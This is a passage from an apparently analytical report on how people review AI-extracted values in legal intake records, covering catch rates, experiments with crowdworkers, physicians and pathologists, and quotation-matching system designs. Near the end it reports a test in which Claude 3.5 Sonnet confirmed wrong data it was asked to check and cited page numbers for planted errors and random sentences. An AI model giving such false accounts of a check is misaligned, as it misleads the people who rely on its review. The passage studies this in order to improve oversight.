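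The first premise depends on the length of the record. At a minute per field, the tenant's six filled fields take six minutes to check, so an office could require reviewers to check each one. At the same pace, a record with a field for each of San Bernardino's 114 questions would take nearly two hours. Williams notes the resulting paradox that verification can take up most of the time the tool saved.

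### How many errors the marks must cover

Suppose a quick look at a field takes 15 seconds and catches 40% of errors, while a careful check takes a minute and catches 80%. In ten minutes, the reviewer can look quickly at all 40 fields or check ten carefully. If 4 of the 40 are wrong, the quick look finds 1.6 errors on average (4 × 0.4).

The careful checks find 4 × r × 0.8 = 3.2r errors, where r is the share of errors that fall within the ten fields she checks:

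| Ten fields checked carefully | r | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Marks cover half of the errors | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Marks cover three quarters | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| Marks cover all errors | 1.00 | 3.2 |

When the screen shows all fields alike, a reviewer with no cues of her own therefore catches more errors by skimming every field than by picking ten to study carefully. Marking fields on the screen helps only if the marked fields contain more than half of the errors, because a quick look catches half the share of errors that a careful check does. If a quick look caught 60% of errors, the marked fields would have to contain more than three quarters of them.

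Marking only unsupported values might not reach that level. In the tenant's record, it would mark just one of the three wrong values, the notice type. It would miss the income, which is based on a passage in the source, and the rent, which is copied verbatim. These calculations also count every error equally, although one missed notice date could matter more than several misspelt names. Experiments are needed to show how people respond to marks in practice.

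A reviewer could also check the marked fields and then skim the rest. With r at 0.75, she would find 2.4 + 0.4 = 2.8 errors, but she would need 17.5 minutes.

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated a similar choice for SNAP, the American food benefit programme. The simulation used the programme's audit data, in which many errors concern income, housing costs or household composition, much as in legal intake. In 27 states and districts, at least 6% of the benefit money was paid in error, the level at which states will have to share the cost of benefits. Chohlas-Wood compared three ways to bring them below 6%. Reviewers could check specific discrepancies flagged by AI, check chosen parts of the cases that a statistical model rated as risky, or check the flagged discrepancies first and then search the unflagged cases.

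The flags alone were enough in 19 of the 27 places, the risk-based checks in 25 and the combination in 26. In California, the flags quickly brought the rate below 6%. In Massachusetts, the detectable errors ran out before the rate was low enough. When Chohlas-Wood changed which types of error the AI could detect, the number of places where flags were enough ranged from 14 to 27, which shows the same dependence on coverage as the table. Where risk-based checks and the combination both worked, the risk-based checks typically cost about seven times as much.

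These results follow from assumed success rates. Chohlas-Wood supposed that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and that a reviewer corrects 80% of the flagged errors, against 50% for a broader check that takes twice as long. Nobody had measured these rates, and Chohlas-Wood calls AI's reliability at this task an open question.

### Errors left after review

Even a respectable catch rate leaves errors in many records, because each record has many fields. Suppose the system gets 5% of values wrong and the reviewer catches 70% of them. Each field then has a 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5% chance of still being wrong after review. If the fields are independent, the share of 40-field records that keep at least one error is

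1 − (1 − 0.015)^40 ≈ 45%.

Without review, 87% of records would contain errors, so the reviewer has helped a lot. To get that share down to 10%, she would have to catch about 95% of wrong values. A more accurate extraction system would also help. If 2% of values were wrong, roughly the rate in the pharmacy test, a 70% catch rate would leave errors in about 21% of records.

Real errors are probably not independent, since one poor phone line can spoil several answers. If errors cluster, fewer than 45% of records will contain an error, but some of those will contain several.

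### Why omissions fall outside the scheme

None of these calculations covers the tenant's heating. Signal detection theory applies to items that a reviewer can accept or reject, and the record has no item for the heating. The false alarm rate also has no obvious meaning for omissions, because nobody can count all the facts that the record correctly leaves out.

Checking for omissions also takes more work, because the reviewer has to redo the job the system was supposed to do. Williams argues that a lawyer who reviews only the output cannot meet the duty to find omissions, even in principle. That is slightly too strong for intake, where a reviewer who knows housing cases may notice that an eviction record contains nothing about repairs. She would still have to go to the source or the tenant to learn what was wrong.

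An office can make some omissions easier to catch by adding a field such as "problems with the home", which gives the reviewer at least a blank or a "none" to check. This works only for facts that the form's designer anticipated and the client mentioned. Chohlas-Wood likewise assumes that AI cannot flag income from a job the applicant never disclosed.

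## Experiments on checking values that are already filled in

In the experiment closest to intake review, people checked numbers that an AI system had supposedly read from a table. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people for short tasks. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A sentence above each table gave a year, an emissions category and a value "according to the AI", and the participant judged whether the value was correct. The categories, called scopes, are a company's direct emissions, emissions from the electricity it buys, and emissions from elsewhere in its supply chain.

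Beck and colleagues wrote these values by hand, rather than taking them from an AI, so that they could decide which were wrong. They modelled the errors on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables. Experts had already worked out the right answers.

Everyone saw the same three tables first. All three values were right for half of the participants and wrong for the other half. The remaining seven tables, four with a wrong value and three with a right one, came in random order, and only these seven count towards the accuracy results. Beck and colleagues also randomly varied whether participants who rejected a value had to enter the right one, and whether the most accurate tenth would earn a bonus.

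Like intake review, the task has a filled-in value, a source to compare it with and a right answer. It is easier in that the source is a small table directly below the value instead of a long interview. Participants also had to judge every value, because each screen covered only one.

### Digits, wrong cells and rules

Participants caught 82% of digit errors, such as confusing two digits, and about 77% of errors where the value was a real number from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of errors that broke a definition in the instructions, such as the rule that a value must cover the whole company, even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen.

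One correct value, from BlackBerry's report, caused even more trouble. Judging it required knowledge of two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Participants wrongly rejected it 79% of the time, far more often than they rejected values that broke a rule. The experiment used few tables, so their peculiarities may explain some of this. Still, when a value depends on a rule that the reviewer doesn't understand, her approval or objection is weak evidence of whether the value is right.

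Most participants seem to have read the table without seeing what was wrong, so inattention is a poor explanation for these misses. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong values and 55 on right ones, and their average time was the same whether they judged a value correctly or not. Beck and colleagues add that people who clicked without reading would have done about equally badly on every table, but accuracy varied a lot between tables.

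The timing results also limit what an office can learn from its logs. If a reviewer spent a minute on the notice date, the office still can't tell whether they noticed the missing month. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy across participants. In a regression that grouped participants by speed and adjusted for their other characteristics, slower participants caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

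The overall accuracy of about 67%, or 4.7 right answers out of seven, gives a rough false alarm rate for ordinary correct values. If the four wrong values were one digit error, one wrong year, one wrong scope and one broken rule, participants would have averaged about 2.7 right answers on those four and another 0.2 on the BlackBerry table. That leaves 1.8 right answers on the other two correct values, so participants would have wrongly rejected about one in ten of these.

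A catch rate of 82% and a false alarm rate of 10% give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.2 for digit errors. The catch rate also depends on how common errors are, and four of the seven scored values were wrong, a far higher share than an office should expect. If only 5% were wrong, a reviewer with the same sensitivity and the best threshold for flagging values would catch about 40% of digit errors when a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, or 79% when a missed error is ten times as bad.

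### First impressions, bonuses and attitudes to AI

Participants who started with three wrong values performed about the same on the other seven tables as those who started with three right ones, though Beck and colleagues had expected the first three to shape how people treated the rest. People may have judged each value afresh, or they may have arrived with an opinion of AI that three tables couldn't change. Either way, ten tables are too few to show how a paralegal would check values after months of mostly correct records.

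The bonus of £0.75 for the top 10%, on top of a payment of £1.95, had no meaningful effect either. A participant with an average chance of winning could expect about seven pence, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of larger rewards or professional consequences. But if people miss rule errors because they don't understand the rule, paying them more wouldn't help much.

Attitudes to AI made more difference. A week before the task, Beck and colleagues had surveyed fewer than half of the participants about AI and automation, apparently as a separate study. Those with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also raised more false alarms. The relationship remained after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time on the task. Participants who had not taken the survey had results similar to those of people who liked AI.

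The sceptics' higher accuracy may not carry over to intake, because four of the seven scored values were wrong. Rejecting all seven would have given 57% accuracy, compared with 43% for accepting them all. Most values in an intake record are right, so a suspicious reviewer could easily be less accurate there than one who accepts everything, though the extra errors she catches might still make her suspicion worthwhile.

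This finding is weak grounds for deciding whom to hire, because the study did not assign attitudes at random and sceptics may differ in other ways that make them better checkers. An office could still use it as a reason not to leave all the checking to the colleague who is keenest on the new system. Beck and colleagues have a similar worry about AI researchers who evaluate automated systems themselves.

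### Having to enter the right value

When participants had to correct each value they rejected, they rejected fewer values. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher than that of the other participants (68% against 66%, p = 0.028), but the difference in accuracy was not significant in the regression.

These results fit together because accuracy counts both kinds of mistake. With four wrong values and three right ones,

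change in accuracy = (3 × fall in false alarm rate − 4 × fall in catch rate) ÷ 7.

As an invented example, suppose the extra typing lowers the catch rate by 3 percentage points. If it also lowers the false alarm rate by 4 points, accuracy stays the same. If it lowers the false alarm rate by 9 points, accuracy rises by about 2 points. In both cases people are less willing to object, and whether that raises or lowers accuracy depends on how many of the values are wrong.

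The results of the raw comparison and the regression differ less than they seem to. A two-point difference is small enough that an adjustment can move it across the usual threshold of significance. One adjustment, for time spent on the task, is debatable because entering corrections takes time and may lead people to look more closely. The safest reading is that the requirement made people object less but did not make them less accurate on this mix of values.

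The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that people are less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so takes extra effort. The experiment does support this claim, but the report omits that false alarms also fell and that accuracy did not change.

For intake, missed errors should count for more than needless corrections. If 5 of 100 values are wrong, the invented shifts of 3 and 4 points would lead the office to miss 0.15 more errors on average and make 3.8 fewer needless corrections. The office would be worse off if one missed error does more harm than about 25 needless corrections, which seems likely for a notice date but unlikely for the spelling of a street.

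An intake reviewer often cannot supply the right value. She may suspect that nothing supports the value "14-day notice", but she would have to call the tenant or see the paper to learn what kind of notice the tenant received. If the form accepts an objection only with a replacement, she has a reason to leave the value alone. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could judge the values and another could correct those the first group rejects. A small office could get some of the same benefit from a button that marks a value as doubtful.

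### Applying the rates to the tenant's record

The table matches the tenant's errors with the closest type in the experiment.

| Field in the tenant's record | Closest error in Beck and colleagues | Catch rate | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income: $1,200 for "twenty-one hundred" | Digit error | 82% | The reviewer has to find the words in a transcript |
| Rent: next month's $1,050 | Right number from the wrong cell | About 77% | A conversation has no column headings |
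| Household size: 4, if the programme would not count the sister | Broken rule | 31% | A paralegal should know the definition better |
| Notice type: "14-day notice" | Invented value, grouped with digit errors | 82%, probably too high | The reviewer has to search the whole transcript |
| Notice date: month inferred | None | No rate | The tables stated the year |
| Heat: not in the record | None | No rate | Every screen contained a value to judge |

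If catching one error doesn't affect the chance of catching another, a reviewer with these rates would correct errors in both income and rent about 63% of the time, but errors in income, rent and household size only about 20% of the time.

These rates come from crowdworkers who had three screens of instructions and two examples, so they are not reliable forecasts for legal staff. The 31% is probably too low for an experienced paralegal, who applies her programme's household definition every day. The 82% and 77% could well be too high, because she has a longer source to search, more fields to check and other work waiting. The order of the rates seems more likely to carry over than the rates themselves, because a value that visibly differs from the source should be easier to catch than one that matches the source but breaks a rule.

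### Physicians and drafted replies

Professional knowledge did not keep reviewers from missing errors in a small medical experiment. Biro and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) had 20 primary care physicians review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in a simulation. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that each physician received 18 drafts, 4 of which contained errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one addressed all four.

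Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. Two were wrong statements: a misspelt medicine and outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two were closer to omissions. One draft missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and another gave general advice about stomach viruses to the family of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

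Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited the text and still left the error in. An edit to an intake record is similarly weak evidence that somebody checked the rest of it. A paralegal may tidy the summary of the tenant's problem without looking at the notice date.

These results don't show that omissions are much harder to catch than wrong statements. Five of the 20 physicians flagged the omission in the child's case, so about 15 missed it. At least 13 missed each of the wrong statements, the misspelt medicine and the outdated advice. With only 20 physicians and one example of each error, a difference of one or two people could easily be chance.

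The omissions in this experiment were also unusually easy to look for. The patient's message was short and the missing warning concerned its main subject, whereas the tenant mentioned her heating in the middle of an interview about an eviction. A physician who knows the signs of ketoacidosis can tell from the message alone which warning is missing. The outdated vaccination advice, however, resembles the rule errors in the emissions tables, because nothing in the patient's message would contradict it.

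The result for the misspelt medicine is harder to reconcile with those of Beck and colleagues. At least 65% of the physicians missed the misspelling, while crowdworkers missed only 18% of digit errors. One plausible reason is that the crowdworkers checked one particular value on each emissions screen, whereas the physicians had to decide which words in a fluent reply to question. If so, an intake summary in prose would be harder to check than a list of fields with the same errors. Neither experiment tested this directly.

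PcMED Project reports that 90% of the physicians found the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use. According to Medical Economics, Biro and colleagues suspected that the many correct drafts had made the physicians less vigilant. Testing this would require another group that saw more or fewer errors. The sample is also small, so if 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 85%.

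### Checking a visible value or entering it again

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked from the tables without a suggested value, so they cannot separate the errors participants missed because they had seen the AI's answer from the errors participants would have made on their own. Someone who misunderstands a definition, for example, might enter the same wrong number in an empty form.

The same question arises in surveys, where clerks turn people's answers into standard codes and others check the codes. In dependent verification, the checker can see the code already assigned. Beck and colleagues took their hypotheses from a 2012 framework by Lyberg and others for this work. According to the framework, people who see an existing code try to save effort, rely on shortcuts, defer to a source they like and assume some logic behind the code. The emissions experiment supports the claim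 about liking and gives some support to the one about effort. It showed no lasting effect of first impressions and did not test the assumption of logic.

Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality if they all saw the same suggestion. Two paralegals who both approve an income of $1,200 on the screen therefore provide less assurance than two who each read the transcript and write down the income themselves.

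Experiments on data entry come closest to comparing the two approaches. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) assigned 195 students to one of three methods for typing in data from 30 paper sheets. One group typed everything once. A second typed everything once and then compared the screen with the paper (visual checking). A third typed everything twice (double entry). The visual checkers left about 30 times as many errors as the double-entry group and were not significantly better than the students who did no checking.

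The students in that experiment checked their own typing. *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011) came closer to intake review by giving 38 students a filled-in spreadsheet with planted errors. Of the 680 values, visual checkers left an average of 12.4 wrong and the double-entry group left 0.5. A third group, who listened while someone read the paper copy aloud, left 1.1 wrong. Only the difference between visual checking and double entry was statistically reliable, partly because the read-aloud group had only seven students. Johnson and colleagues do not state how many errors they planted, so these figures don't give a catch rate.

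A larger follow-up, *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019), had 412 students look for planted errors in 20 sheets and again found double entry the most accurate method. Reading aloud with a partner had looked promising earlier, but students who read aloud alone were often substantially more accurate. Reading aloud alone was also faster than double entry, but it beat visual checking for only one type of data.

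Visual checking did badly in the 2011 spreadsheet experiment, yet Beck's participants caught 82% of digit errors. The time available per value probably explains part of the difference. The students in the 2011 experiment had a 90-minute session, including practice, to check 25 sheets with 34 values on each. That is at most about six seconds per value, whereas Beck's participants spent nearly a minute. A paralegal with 114 answers to review probably spends closer to the students' time on each one.

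These experiments do not isolate the effect of seeing the first value, because double entry both requires the typist to read every value in the source and has the computer flag each mismatch. Either could account for the improvement. In intake, double entry would also miss an error if the paralegal misunderstood the household definition in the same way as the AI, because both entries would be 4.

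### Wrong advice in pathology

In some experiments, wrong advice seldom overturned a correct judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they assessed the same images with a working AI system's estimate on the screen. The system was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An answer counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the level required for one kind of DNA test.

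In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer. Rosbach and colleagues note that an earlier review of medical studies found similar rates, from 6% to 11%. In another 29 assessments, an expert corrected a wrong answer with the AI's help. Switches across the 25% line therefore did slightly more harm than good, although the experts' estimates were on average closer to the true percentages with the AI's help.

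The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, so it does not mean that experts caught 93% of the AI's errors. In many of the assessments, the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, so wrong advice could not have overturned a correct judgement. If it could have done so in 140 cases (an invented number), the 38 reversals would be 27% of those cases. A meta-analysis that Rosbach and colleagues cite used a different measure and found that wrong advice from clinical systems made a wrong decision 26% more likely.

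The design could also exaggerate the effect. Tumour percentages are hard to judge by eye, and an expert who says 23% might say 27% two weeks later, even without advice. Since the round with AI always came second and no group repeated the task without AI, some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency.

The experts gave the AI's number almost as much weight as their own first estimate. If an expert had first said 20% and the AI said 40%, the final answer would typically be around 30%, which is on the other side of the threshold. Moving halfway towards independent advice can be sensible when the true number is uncertain. It makes less sense in intake, where the tenant's rent is either $950 or $1,050 and the average is wrong. The effect might carry over to fields that need an estimate, such as the monthly income of someone with irregular shifts.

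For half of the images, the experts had only ten seconds. Reversals were equally common with and without the time limit, at 19 of 280 assessments in each case. But when the AI misled experts, their answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it. The numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, and a ten-second limit does not closely reproduce the pressure of a busy office.

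More experienced experts relied less on the AI. The experts' training may explain why the effect was fairly small, and a new intake volunteer might be easier to mislead. The experts also felt more confident when they had the AI's estimate, and those who were more confident in the second round had tended to follow it more closely. An office shouldn't take a reviewer's confidence in a record as evidence that she has checked it.

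## System designs that show where each value came from

Unlike the participants in the emissions experiment, an intake reviewer has to search a long transcript, so a screen that showed the passage behind each value would save her time. But a language model can get the reference wrong as easily as the value. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) tested the obvious method of numbering a document's sentences and asking the model which ones its answer came from. The model was then asked the same question with only those sentences to read. For roughly half of the references, it did not give the same answer again. The paper's worked example uses GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so newer models may do better.

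A system can have the model copy out the supporting words and use an ordinary program to find them in the source, instead of relying on the model to give their position. *Attributable by Construction* (2026), which describes a way to summarise several documents, takes this approach because models miscount positions in a text. Its system drops any claim whose quotation the program cannot match.

### Finding the quotation before writing the value

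Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, describe a legal system that works this way. Their Default Assistant, which Stanford researchers designed with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, helps people review requests for judgment against debtors who never responded. It answers questions such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment. The steps are:

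1. Optical character recognition turns the case files into text, which the system stores page by page.
2. A search selects the 4 or 10 pages that best fit the question.
3. A language model, GPT-4.1, copies out the quotations and tables needed to answer it.
4. A program looks for each quotation in the files, ignoring spacing and tolerating small differences. It finds tables by their values.
5. The program replaces the model's copy with the original text and discards anything it could not find.
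6. The model receives the remaining passages and writes a recommendation, with an explanation that cites them.

The reviewer sees the recommendation, the explanation and the quotations, each with a link to its page. Worledge and colleagues chose this order partly because earlier research had found fewer unsupported claims when a model identified its evidence first than when it wrote and cited at the same time. (In their own trial, law students with the assistant were faster and more accurate than those without it.)

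For intake, the last step would produce a value for a field instead of a recommendation. Suppose the transcript of the invented tenant's interview reads "I make about twenty-one hundred a month", and the model miscopies this as "I make about twelve hundred a month". One common measure of similarity doubles the number of characters that two texts share in the same order and divides by their combined length. Without spaces, that gives

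2 × 27 ÷ (33 + 29) ≈ 87%.

A program that accepts any match above 80% would find the passage and restore "twenty-one hundred", so the last step would start from the tenant's own words. The model could still convert them to $1,200, but the reviewer would then see that wrong number next to "twenty-one hundred".

The notice type, by contrast, should stay blank because the tenant never said what kind of notice she received. If the model invents the quotation "They gave me a fourteen-day notice for not paying", the program finds nothing similar and discards it, which leaves no passage to support a value. An office would be wise to have the program keep the field blank, since a model with no evidence might fill it in anyway.

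### How close the match must be

Requiring an exact match is too strict for many uses. It would have discarded 74 of the 100 outputs that Bendová and colleagues compared with the Slovak verdicts, while a 95% match threshold would have discarded three.

Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, used the exact quotation test anyway, on about 10.8 million possible values. The pipeline fills in traits such as toxicity and adult size from descriptions of about 410,000 plants, aquatic species and pets. The model left 37.47% of the values blank, and the quotation test rejected another 9.46%. A check of permitted fields and values rejected only 0.09%, so an office that checks only the format of its records would miss most of what a quotation test catches. The quotation test presumably also rejected some genuine passages that the model had copied with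 small errors.

The test also needs checking. Every stored value should have passed it, but Wang found that only 90.12% of the stored quotations appeared word for word in the source.

Someone has to choose the threshold for a more tolerant test. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) reports that 0.63% of quotations failed at a threshold of 70% and 1.44% at 80%, excluding text about tables and figures. These small percentages don't show that a tolerant test can accept a quotation that reverses the original meaning. "I got a 14-day notice" is about 87% similar to "I never got a 14-day notice", the same score as for the miscopied income, so the program would accept both errors. Because the Default Assistant restores the original text, the reviewer at least sees the word "never".

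Discarding a quotation can also leave a gap in the record when the value was right and only the quotation was garbled. For a notice date, a blank is probably still better than an invented date, because it prompts a call to the tenant.

An alternative design keeps the value and marks how well its quotation matched the source. *TASCopilot* (Jacobson, Purohit and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for neutron experiments that distinguishes quotations found in the cited passage, found elsewhere in the paper, matched approximately or not found at all. An intake screen could show the same four categories, though a busy reviewer may not want that many.

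### LEXI, SCILIRE and EviStreams

LEXI, a tool for lawyers who examine a company's documents before a takeover, comes closest to a screen that separates verbatim from inferred values. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and the German law firm GÖRG are building. For each field, the model returns an answer, an explanation and one or more quotations with page numbers. It labels the answer "exact" if it copied the text, "inferred" if it deduced or reformatted something, and "not found" if the document lacks the information. A program then searches for the quotations, and the screen highlights only the passages the program finds.

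The highlight deserves more trust than the label because the model assigns the label, while the highlight depends on a search that the model cannot influence once it has given its quotation. LEXI has no label for an unsupported value, and could hardly have one, because a model that can identify an answer as unsupported should return "not found" instead. The tenant's "14-day notice" would therefore be labelled "exact" or "inferred", and a missing highlight would be the reviewer's only warning.

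LEXI also treats a model's answer as a proposal until a lawyer has reviewed it, and only reviewed findings go into the client report. A legal aid office could use the same rule to stop an unreviewed name from counting as a completed conflict check. The rule would need an exception for urgent matters, since staff should get an alert about a possible eviction deadline before anyone has approved it. Under this rule, an answer also counts as reviewed when someone clicks to approve it without checking it carefully.

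The evidence that LEXI extracts answers accurately is limited. An expert compared 41 answers from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini with reference answers, and all 41 matched. A system that gets one answer in 14 wrong would still match all 41 about 5% of the time, and it would average nearly three errors in a 40-field record. The expert did not compare the quotations, so the test doesn't show whether the passages LEXI quotes support its answers. No one has yet studied reviewers using the system, and Hübers and colleagues show its screens only as schematic drawings.

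*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SCILIRE, a system from the Australian science agency CSIRO that turns research papers into tables. SCILIRE searches for the extracted value instead of a quotation, and shows on a graded scale how closely each value matches the document. Users can also ask for the three paragraphs that best fit a value, with the matching words in bold. In interviews, some users preferred these paragraphs and others went straight to the original paper.

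The table shows how the two displays might treat the tenant's record. The entries are guesses based on the designs, not test results.

| Field in the record | LEXI's label and highlight | SCILIRE's match | Is the value right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent: $1,050 | Exact, with highlight | Strong | No, this is the future rent |
| Service: posting on the door | Inferred, with highlight | Partial | Yes |
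| Notice date: 3 November | Inferred, with highlight | Partial | Unknown until someone asks |
| Notice type: 14-day notice | Exact or inferred, no highlight if the quotation is invented | Weak or partial | No basis in the source |
| Heat: not in the record | Nothing to label | Nothing to match | Omission |

The wrong rent scores highest in both systems, while the correct method of service appears less certain because the tenant said "taped" rather than "posting". Match strength measures shared wording, which is weak evidence for short values. A household size of 4, for example, could match a 4 in the tenant's street number.

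EviStreams, a platform for medical reviews from the University of Pennsylvania, pairs each value with a quotation and page number. *EVISTREAMS* (Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) describes no program that searches for the quotation, so the reviewer has to confirm that it exists. Anyone who changes a value attaches a supporting quotation, and the platform keeps both versions. In legal intake, a lawyer who later picks up the file could see why a paralegal changed the notice date. But each correction would take more work, and Beck and colleagues found that people objected less often when they had to enter the right value.

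### Real quotations that don't support the value

*PAGR* (2026), a theoretical framework for systems that answer from retrieved sources, distinguishes what a passage states from what a model believes it states. Anyone can check what the passage states by reading it, but finding the quotation there doesn't show whether the model read it correctly.

A quotation can match the tenant's words without supporting the extracted value. For the rent, the model copied her words exactly and the program found them, but they concern the future rent. The same error could occur with the notice type. If the model quotes her sentence "I found a notice taped to my door", the program will find it, but the last step may still add "14-day", which the sentence doesn't mention.

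How often this happens seems to depend on the source. Wang checked 100 values outside the high-risk fields and the quotation supported the value every time, but each source text was a short description of a single species. Kosuri and colleagues found many more chances for confusion in medical papers that report several treatments at several times. In a sample chosen to contain many errors, they attributed 298 discrepancies to the models, and in 160 of these the model had confused treatment groups, time points, patient groups or similar details. Most of the wrong values probably appear somewhere in the paper, so searching for the quotation would not have stopped them. An intake interview that mentions two rents and a sister who stays "some weeks" is more like these papers than like a description of one plant.

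A clearer field definition can prevent some of these errors. "Monthly rent" could mean either of the tenant's figures, so a better definition would be "rent the tenant owes now, not an announced increase." When Kosuri and colleagues added hints, rules and examples to their field descriptions, results improved in 40 of 51 comparisons. The median gain was only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed and wrong values, but on one form about diagnostic tests, Claude's score fell from 0.72 to 0.25 without the extra instructions. An office might therefore focus on clarifying the few fields that clients' answers often make ambiguous.

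### The wrong passage, the wrong speaker and the missing fact

A correct value can also come with a link to the wrong place. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extraction from business documents, gives credit only when both the value and its citation are correct. The best system scored 84.9% when it had to cite the right page but 46.4% when it had to point to the right word. Another system's page score fell from 61.7% on short documents to zero on long ones. A reviewer sent to the right page still has to pick out the value from similar ones.

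In an interview, the similar candidates may contradict each other. Suppose the tenant says she found the notice "on the third" and ten minutes later corrects this to the fifth. A link to her first answer would be accurate but would give the reviewer no reason to look for the correction. LEXI processes long documents in overlapping parts and then has a model reconcile the answers, which might catch the conflict, but showing the reviewer both passages would be safer.

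A quotation found in the source also does not show that the tenant remembered the day correctly or that the speech recogniser transcribed it correctly. The same problem takes an unusual form in Wang's data, where another language model wrote the species descriptions. As Wang acknowledges, an exact quotation can repeat that model's error.

Omissions are the hardest errors to deal with, because these systems look only for the facts they have been told to find, and no field covers the tenant's heating. The Default Assistant could also miss a fact that has a field if the initial search didn't select the right page, though Worledge and colleagues report that this was rare in their development cases.

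A "not found" entry can also be wrong. Of the 298 model errors in EviStreams, 138 were omissions, and in 63 of those the system recorded a value as not reported although it was in the source paper. A reviewer has to search the source to check such an entry.

### Can software check the support as well?

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance* offers an automatic check that runs the same question on the cited passage alone. If the answer changes, there is a problem with the passage or the value. This could work well for the notice type, because "I found a notice taped to my door" on its own gives a model little basis for answering "14-day notice".

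The method would work less well for the rent. The model would probably repeat the error if it were given only "it's going to be $1,050", but it might correct the error if it were also given the previous sentence, in which the tenant says she pays $950. The method selects short passages because people can read them quickly, but a short passage may leave out the words that would expose the error.

A second model could also review the record, but an early test of AI review went badly. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check data that a person had extracted from ten documents about health and urban planning. The model found 2 of the 39 errors they had planted, and it confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates. They had also swapped columns and rows, which left 40 cells with text from the wrong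 field or document. The model detected none of these and cited page numbers for them. It also cited page numbers for two of the four random sentences they had inserted.

That result comes from a test in autumn 2024 that used a single model, deliberately simple instructions and five documents at a time, so it is weak evidence of what a current model could do with one transcript and one field. The false page numbers are still a useful warning, because they look just like evidence of a careful check. An office that wants a model to review its records should first test whether the model finds errors the office already knows about.

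Running the extraction twice and sending disagreements to a person is simpler. Wang's data give a rough idea of the extra work. In that database, 2,064 values had results from more than one version of the pipeline, and the results differed for 26.5% of them, though some may differ only in wording. If intake were similar, a person would have to check about ten fields in a 40-field record. Agreement would also be weak evidence that the rent is correct, since both runs could return the same wrong figure.

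Confidence scores have a similar weakness. Wang's model labelled 81.57% of the stored values as high confidence and the rest as medium. The high-confidence share was over 99% for some numbers that the text states directly, such as a temperature range, but between 41% and 67% for traits that need more inference, such as how hard a plant is to propagate. The label therefore seems to depend partly on whether the source states the value, so the tenant's wrong rent would be labelled high confidence.

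A high-confidence label doesn't by itself show that a value is more likely to be correct. In Wang's two small audits, all 150 sampled values were accepted, so the audits cannot show a difference in accuracy between high-confidence and medium-confidence values. Jacobson and colleagues propose using human judgements to calibrate a model's confidence rather than assuming it is reliable. An office could do this by comparing a sample of records with the recordings and counting the errors at each confidence level. Until it has those counts, a "high confidence" label next to the $1,050 could lead the reviewer to skip the field without good reason.

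## Experiments on source links, highlights and warning marks

A direct test of the intake screen would give reviewers the same record with and without marks for inferred and unsupported values, then count the errors they caught. No such test was found for legal intake, though one may exist. The available evidence is indirect and comes from studies of people who read medical notes, checked basketball reports, corrected computer code or solved mazes.

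The closest study is a small one in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*. Eight people judged answers that a language model had extracted from documents. They saw answers with passages chosen by the paper's method, with passages from an ordinary search, and with no passages. They rated the method's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness on average, but long passages were hard to interpret without highlighting.

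People may rate a link highly because it saves time or makes them feel more confident, so a high rating doesn't show that they caught more errors. Similarly, the attorney's top rating for the Missouri eligibility tool didn't show that its intakes were complete. Experiments therefore need to measure speed, trust and catch rate separately.

### Four experiments with links and highlights

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) linked phrases in an AI summary to the matching words in a patient's medical note. Hovering over a phrase highlighted its source passage. Twenty people completed eight questions about such notes, half with links and half without. For four of the questions, the summary contained a real GPT-4 error that either contradicted the note or added something the note didn't support. To answer correctly, readers had to notice the conflict and select every right option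 from a list of five.

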